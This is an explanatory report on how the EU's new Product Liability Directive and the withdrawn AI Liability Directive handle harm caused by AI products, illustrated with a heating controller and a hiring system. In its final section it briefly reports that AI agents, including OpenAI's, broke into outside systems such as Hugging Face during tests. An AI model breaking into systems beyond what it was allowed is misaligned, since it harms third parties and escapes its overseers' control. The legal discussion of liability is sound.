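The patient's argument seems stronger in this case, because a simple safeguard against a known type of failure was available. But the recital concerns how courts identify a defect, not when the defence applies, and recitals cannot override the articles. The lawmakers did not exclude AI from the defence, yet it would be almost useless to AI companies if general knowledge that AI is unpredictable always defeated it. The defence may still apply to a type of failure that no researcher had yet described. No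 court has decided the question, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

Whichever argument wins, once the error is known after the first accident, the company can no longer say that nobody could have discovered it. If it does not correct the app, it will find it very hard to defend itself against a claim from the next patient.

### When the new rules start to apply

The new rules apply to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. As first published, they covered only products from after that date, and the 1985 directive covers only products from before it, so neither law would have covered a product that went on sale that day. The Official Journal of the European Union corrected the date in May 2026, and the EU's consolidated text includes the correction.

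Older products stay under the 1985 directive. If a manufacturer put a robot on the market in November 2026 and sends a faulty update in 2028, the old rules normally apply, and the manufacturer can still argue that the robot was safe when sold. The old rules also exclude property damage below 500 euros and let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability at no less than 70 million euros. The new directive removes the threshold and forbids caps.

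The new rules probably apply if the update is a substantial modification, because the robot then counts as a new product. This matters for chatbots, whose providers may replace the underlying model several times a year. A chatbot that went online in 2024 could come under the new directive if its provider installs a very different model in 2027, but not if the provider only fixes a minor bug.

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. Austria seems likely to miss the deadline. Public consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

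Such a delay can hurt victims, because a directive is addressed to governments and people generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. Until Austria passes its new law, its courts can interpret the existing law in line with the directive only as far as the wording allows. Someone who loses compensation because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

Romania has the same deadline and little freedom over the content of its law, since member states may adopt stricter or more lenient rules only where the directive allows it, as it does for the development-risk defence.

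## How victims prove a claim, and the AI law that was withdrawn

Under Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim who sues in time still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. National law determines how certain the court has to be.

Suppose a landlord buys an AI heating controller in 2027. It learns when the tenant is at home and switches the heaters on and off. One night the controller overheats and burns the tenant's hand. A doctor's report proves her injury, but the defect is much harder to prove. An engineer could open an old thermostat and find a stuck contact. Here, a learned model kept the heating on, and that model may run on the manufacturer's server and may have changed since the accident. That server also holds the records of temperatures and commands. The manufacturer says an electrician must have wired the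 unit badly.

Before AI was common, claims often failed for lack of evidence. The European Parliament's committee report cites a Commission finding that problems in proving the defect or its link to the damage account for 53 per cent of rejected claims. It also cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of claims succeeded between 2000 and 2016. Neither figure includes people who never sued because they had no evidence.

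### Disclosure of evidence

Under Article 9, the tenant can get the records by presenting enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The manufacturer then has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Photographs of the scorched unit and the doctor's report would probably be enough. The committees had written only that courts "may" order disclosure.

The tenant can ask only for evidence that is necessary and proportionate, such as the temperature readings from the week of the accident and the manufacturer's overheating tests, not every document about the product. According to the recitals in the text of the Council of the European Union, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling data it already has. If the cost and effort are reasonable, the court can also require it to present the evidence in an understandable form, such as a table of temperatures rather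 than a copy of the model.

The manufacturer may object that the logs reveal trade secrets. The court has to weigh that interest, but it can order disclosure and still protect the secrets by blacking out passages or limiting who may read the documents and attend the hearing. The manufacturer can also request evidence. The tenant may have to hand over her photographs of how the unit was installed if the manufacturer shows why it needs them.

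Article 9 covers only the parties to the case. If the landlord has kept the burnt controller and the tenant is not suing him, whether she can have it examined depends on national law. The committees also wanted national consumer authorities to give victims guidance, and wanted member states to be able to empower consumer bodies to help gather evidence. Botoş had mentioned such help in October 2023, but the final articles do not require it.

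### When a court presumes a defect

If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the logs when it has a duty to disclose them, the court must presume under Article 10(2)(a) that the controller was defective. The refusal does not trigger this presumption if the court finds the request excessive.

A manufacturer that never kept logs has none to withhold. The court still presumes a defect if a safety law required the product to record its operation and the product could not do so. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have this ability, but an ordinary household heating controller probably isn't high-risk.

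Missing logs are one example of a broader rule in Article 10(2)(b). A court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the law required a cut-off switch and the controller had none, the tenant could use this rule. A wrong energy-efficiency label would not help her, because such labels are not meant to prevent burns.

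The tenant may not need the logs. Under Article 10(2)(c), a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A controller that becomes hot enough to burn someone looks similar, but the tenant would have to show that the controller malfunctioned, and the manufacturer blames the wiring. The committees would have limited this rule to normal use "as intended by the manufacturer". The final wording is broader and would cover a tenant who hangs a towel near the unit, if people predictably do that.

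She also has to connect the defect to her injury. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link once the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. For example, the court would presume that overheating caused a burn, but she would need other evidence that it caused an asthma attack a week later.

It is less clear whether a presumed defect counts as "established". It probably does, because a court treats a presumed fact as proved until the defendant disproves it. But if the manufacturer has withheld the logs, nobody knows exactly what the defect was, so the court cannot easily say what damage it typically causes. The tenant would do best to describe the defect as a lack of protection against overheating, whatever the software error was.

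### When the evidence is too complex

The manufacturer might instead disclose everything, including thousands of temperature readings and a neural network that even its own engineers cannot fully explain. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the tenant faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely.

The claimant has to argue that proving her case is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty. According to the recitals, she also does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make causation hard to prove. Such an explanation would require knowledge she lacks. The court considers factors such as the technology, the data and the causal link. Machine learning is one example given of complex technology.

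She still needs evidence that a defect is likely. An engineer might testify that the controller kept the heat on after its sensor had detected a dangerous temperature, and that the wiring shows no fault. Alternatively, if a court has already found another controller from the same production series defective, the recitals allow a court to treat hers as defective too.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions under Article 10(5). It might prove that the electrician connected the heaters to the wrong terminals and the controller worked properly, or that the tenant burned her hand on a kettle. It can also dispute that the case is excessively difficult to prove, or rely on a separate defence such as the development-risk defence. A manufacturer that withholds its logs may lose its best evidence, so companies with a good case have a reason to disclose.

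### The dispute over the burden of proof

Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament wanted to go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer would have to prove that its product was not defective. They argued that consumers harmed by complex technical products could obtain justice only this way, according to Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023). The heating case illustrates their argument, because the manufacturer designed and tested the controller and holds the records.

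The Commission refused, because a reversal would expose manufacturers to much higher liability risks and could hamper innovation and raise prices. Botoş and Arimont were also against it. The argument then moved to the exact strength of the evidence that a claimant in a complex case should need:

| Text | What the claimant must show in an excessively difficult case |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal (2022) | The product contributed to the damage, and a defect or its causal role is likely |
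| Co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement (2023) | The defect and its causal role are "highly likely" |
| Committee report (2023) | It is possible that the product contributed to the damage, and a defect or its causal role is possible |
| Final directive (2024) | A defect, its causal role or both are likely, depending on what is too difficult to prove |

Business groups criticized the committees' version. DOT Europe said it would be a "de-facto reversal" unless lawmakers clarified what technical or scientific complexity meant. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (2023) objected in *Product Liability Directive* that the mere possibility of a defect would force a company to "prove its innocence". Jurzyca and Złotowski, the Conservative critics on the committees, also described the change as a reversal. In *Consumers may lose more than they gain from new liability rules*, their political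 group, the ECR Group, predicted more court cases and higher spending on insurance and lawyers.

These critics had a point about the word "possible", because almost any product present at an accident might have caused it. The committees had also deleted the Commission's recital about avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof. The final directive restores both that aim and the word "likely".

As a rough illustration, suppose the evidence makes a defect 60 per cent probable. In a country whose courts demand near certainty, the tenant would lose under the ordinary rule, but under Article 10(4) she would win unless the manufacturer disproved the defect. If the probability were only 20 per cent, she would lose under the final directive. The committees' wording might have helped her, because a defect with a 20 per cent probability is still possible. Under a full reversal she would have needed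 no evidence of a defect. The directive sets no percentages, and courts in different countries may understand "likely" differently.

The directive eases the burden of proof without reversing it, because the tenant always has to prove something before the manufacturer has to disprove anything. Once she has done so, the manufacturer is in much the same position as under a reversal. Businesses had hoped courts would have more discretion than the final text gives them. The American Chamber of Commerce had welcomed a summary of the December 2023 deal in which courts "may" ease the burden, but under the final text they "shall" presume a defect when the conditions are met. The Socialists and Greens did not get the reversal they wanted, though every member of both groups who took part in the committee vote supported the compromise. They got much of what they wanted for AI cases, since a claimant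 does not have to explain the system and a company that hides evidence faces a presumption against it.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on the same day it proposed the Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive was meant for claims based on fault, including the breach of a legal duty. It would have made evidence easier for victims to get, but it would not have created a new right to compensation. National law would still have determined what counts as fault and which losses a victim can recover.

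| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Defect | Fault |
| Who can sue | People | People and companies |
| Who can be sued | Manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers | Developers, suppliers and users of AI systems |
| Harm | Injury, damage to property, loss of private data | Any harm that national law compensates |
| Special disclosure rules | All products | High-risk AI systems only |
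| Presumptions | Defect and causal link | Breach of duty, and the link between the breach and the AI system's output |

The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* calls the second presumption a "presumption of causality". To use it, the claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output had led to the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output. For systems that were not high-risk, it would do so only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court would also presume the breach.

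The tenant would gain little from this law in a claim against the manufacturer. She would have to prove fault, and because the controller is probably not high-risk, she would depend on national rules to get the logs. Product liability gives her a better claim.

The proposal would have been more useful against other defendants and for other victims. If the landlord had set the controller up for the wrong type of heater, against the instructions, the tenant could have used the presumption against him. Product liability does not apply to him because he neither made nor supplied the controller. A bakery on the ground floor that lost its ovens in the resulting fire could also have relied on the proposal. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* confirms that the proposal covered harm to companies and organisations.

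### Discrimination by a hiring system

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications. The system was trained on past decisions in which the company rarely hired people over 55, and it gives a qualified woman of 58 a low score. She doesn't get an interview and loses the chance of a salary, a loss the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

The withdrawn law would have made her claim easier. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* makes this point about recruitment cases in general. The AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk, so she could have asked a court to order the developer to disclose its bias tests. If the developer refused, the court would have presumed the breach she was trying to prove, perhaps of a duty to check the training data for bias. It could then have presumed that this breach led to the low score. She would still have had to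 show that she was denied the interview because of the score, and the value of that lost chance would have depended on national law.

She can already bring a claim against the employer under EU equal-treatment law, which forbids age discrimination. Once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But in *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. Equal-treatment law also generally gives her no claim against the software's developer.

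Other victims, such as people who lose their savings through a faulty trading program or companies whose business is damaged by an AI system, depend more heavily on national law. No EU-wide rules on fault-based AI claims cover these losses. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that fault-based AI claims in general fall back on national tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. The evidence a victim can get will therefore vary from country to country.

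### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

Parliament had promised consumers both laws in its 2023 press releases, but in their report that October the committees deleted a reference to the AI Liability Directive from recital 9. The deletion does not prove that they opposed the directive, because the recital still protected fault-based claims in general and Parliament had suspended work on the directive until it adopted the AI Act.

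In July 2024 the Commission updated the proposal to match the AI Act and gave companies that use AI more responsibility, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The legal affairs committee had put Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP, in charge of the bill. He saw overlaps with product liability but also enough gaps to justify a second law. In January 2025 he argued that the bill could bring together 27 national liability systems, but he was willing to consider dropping it if it added nothing for businesses, consumers or governments.

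Złotowski, who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, wanted to reject the proposal outright. He said it would hurt business and that lawmakers should first see the full effect of the Product Liability Directive. Svenja Hahn, a German member of Botoş's former group, Renew, called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary". She said many of the people she had consulted knew of no case that existing law didn't cover. But the hiring case suggests that the law may already cover an injury without giving the victim any realistic way to prove it.

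On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that the Commission said it would consider whether to propose something else. In a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin, Voss accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach" that only helped large technology companies. His draft report was not due until June, so the Commission made its decision before Parliament had taken a position.

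The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American pressure may have played a part, but that the proposal was already in trouble. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, sued the Commission for documents that might show whether the pressure contributed.

The internal market committee backed the Commission in May, rejecting the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal at the end of July. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave the further reason that governments would have applied the directive "in different ways", Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. That is an argument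 against using a directive more than against liability rules for AI. A study for Parliament in September 2024 had already recommended a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every EU country.

Another study, which Parliament published on 24 July 2025, found both the Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for high-risk AI. It recommended separate strict liability rules for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. Parliament had asked for something similar in a 2020 resolution that Voss drafted. The study's advice does not bind members.

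The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the legal affairs committee decided by a large majority not to challenge it in court. In *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that the centre-right firmly opposed a challenge and that progressive members gave way to avoid harming another lawsuit.

Botoş left Parliament seven months before the Commission announced the withdrawal. Kroet's report on the decision mentions several politicians but not him. He may have commented elsewhere, but no statement by him on the withdrawal is known.

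### Calls for a new law

The question came up again in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into outside computer systems during tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when such tests cause harm.

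Product liability law does not cover these incidents well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but only individuals can claim under the directive. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it had neither placed the system on the EU market nor put it into service there, which may be true of a model still in testing.

In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly imposes duties and fines. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, points out that a fine can punish a company without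 compensating the victim.

Voss proposed international inspections of AI, with mandatory testing and liability requirements. The Commission defended the withdrawal and offered no replacement. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).
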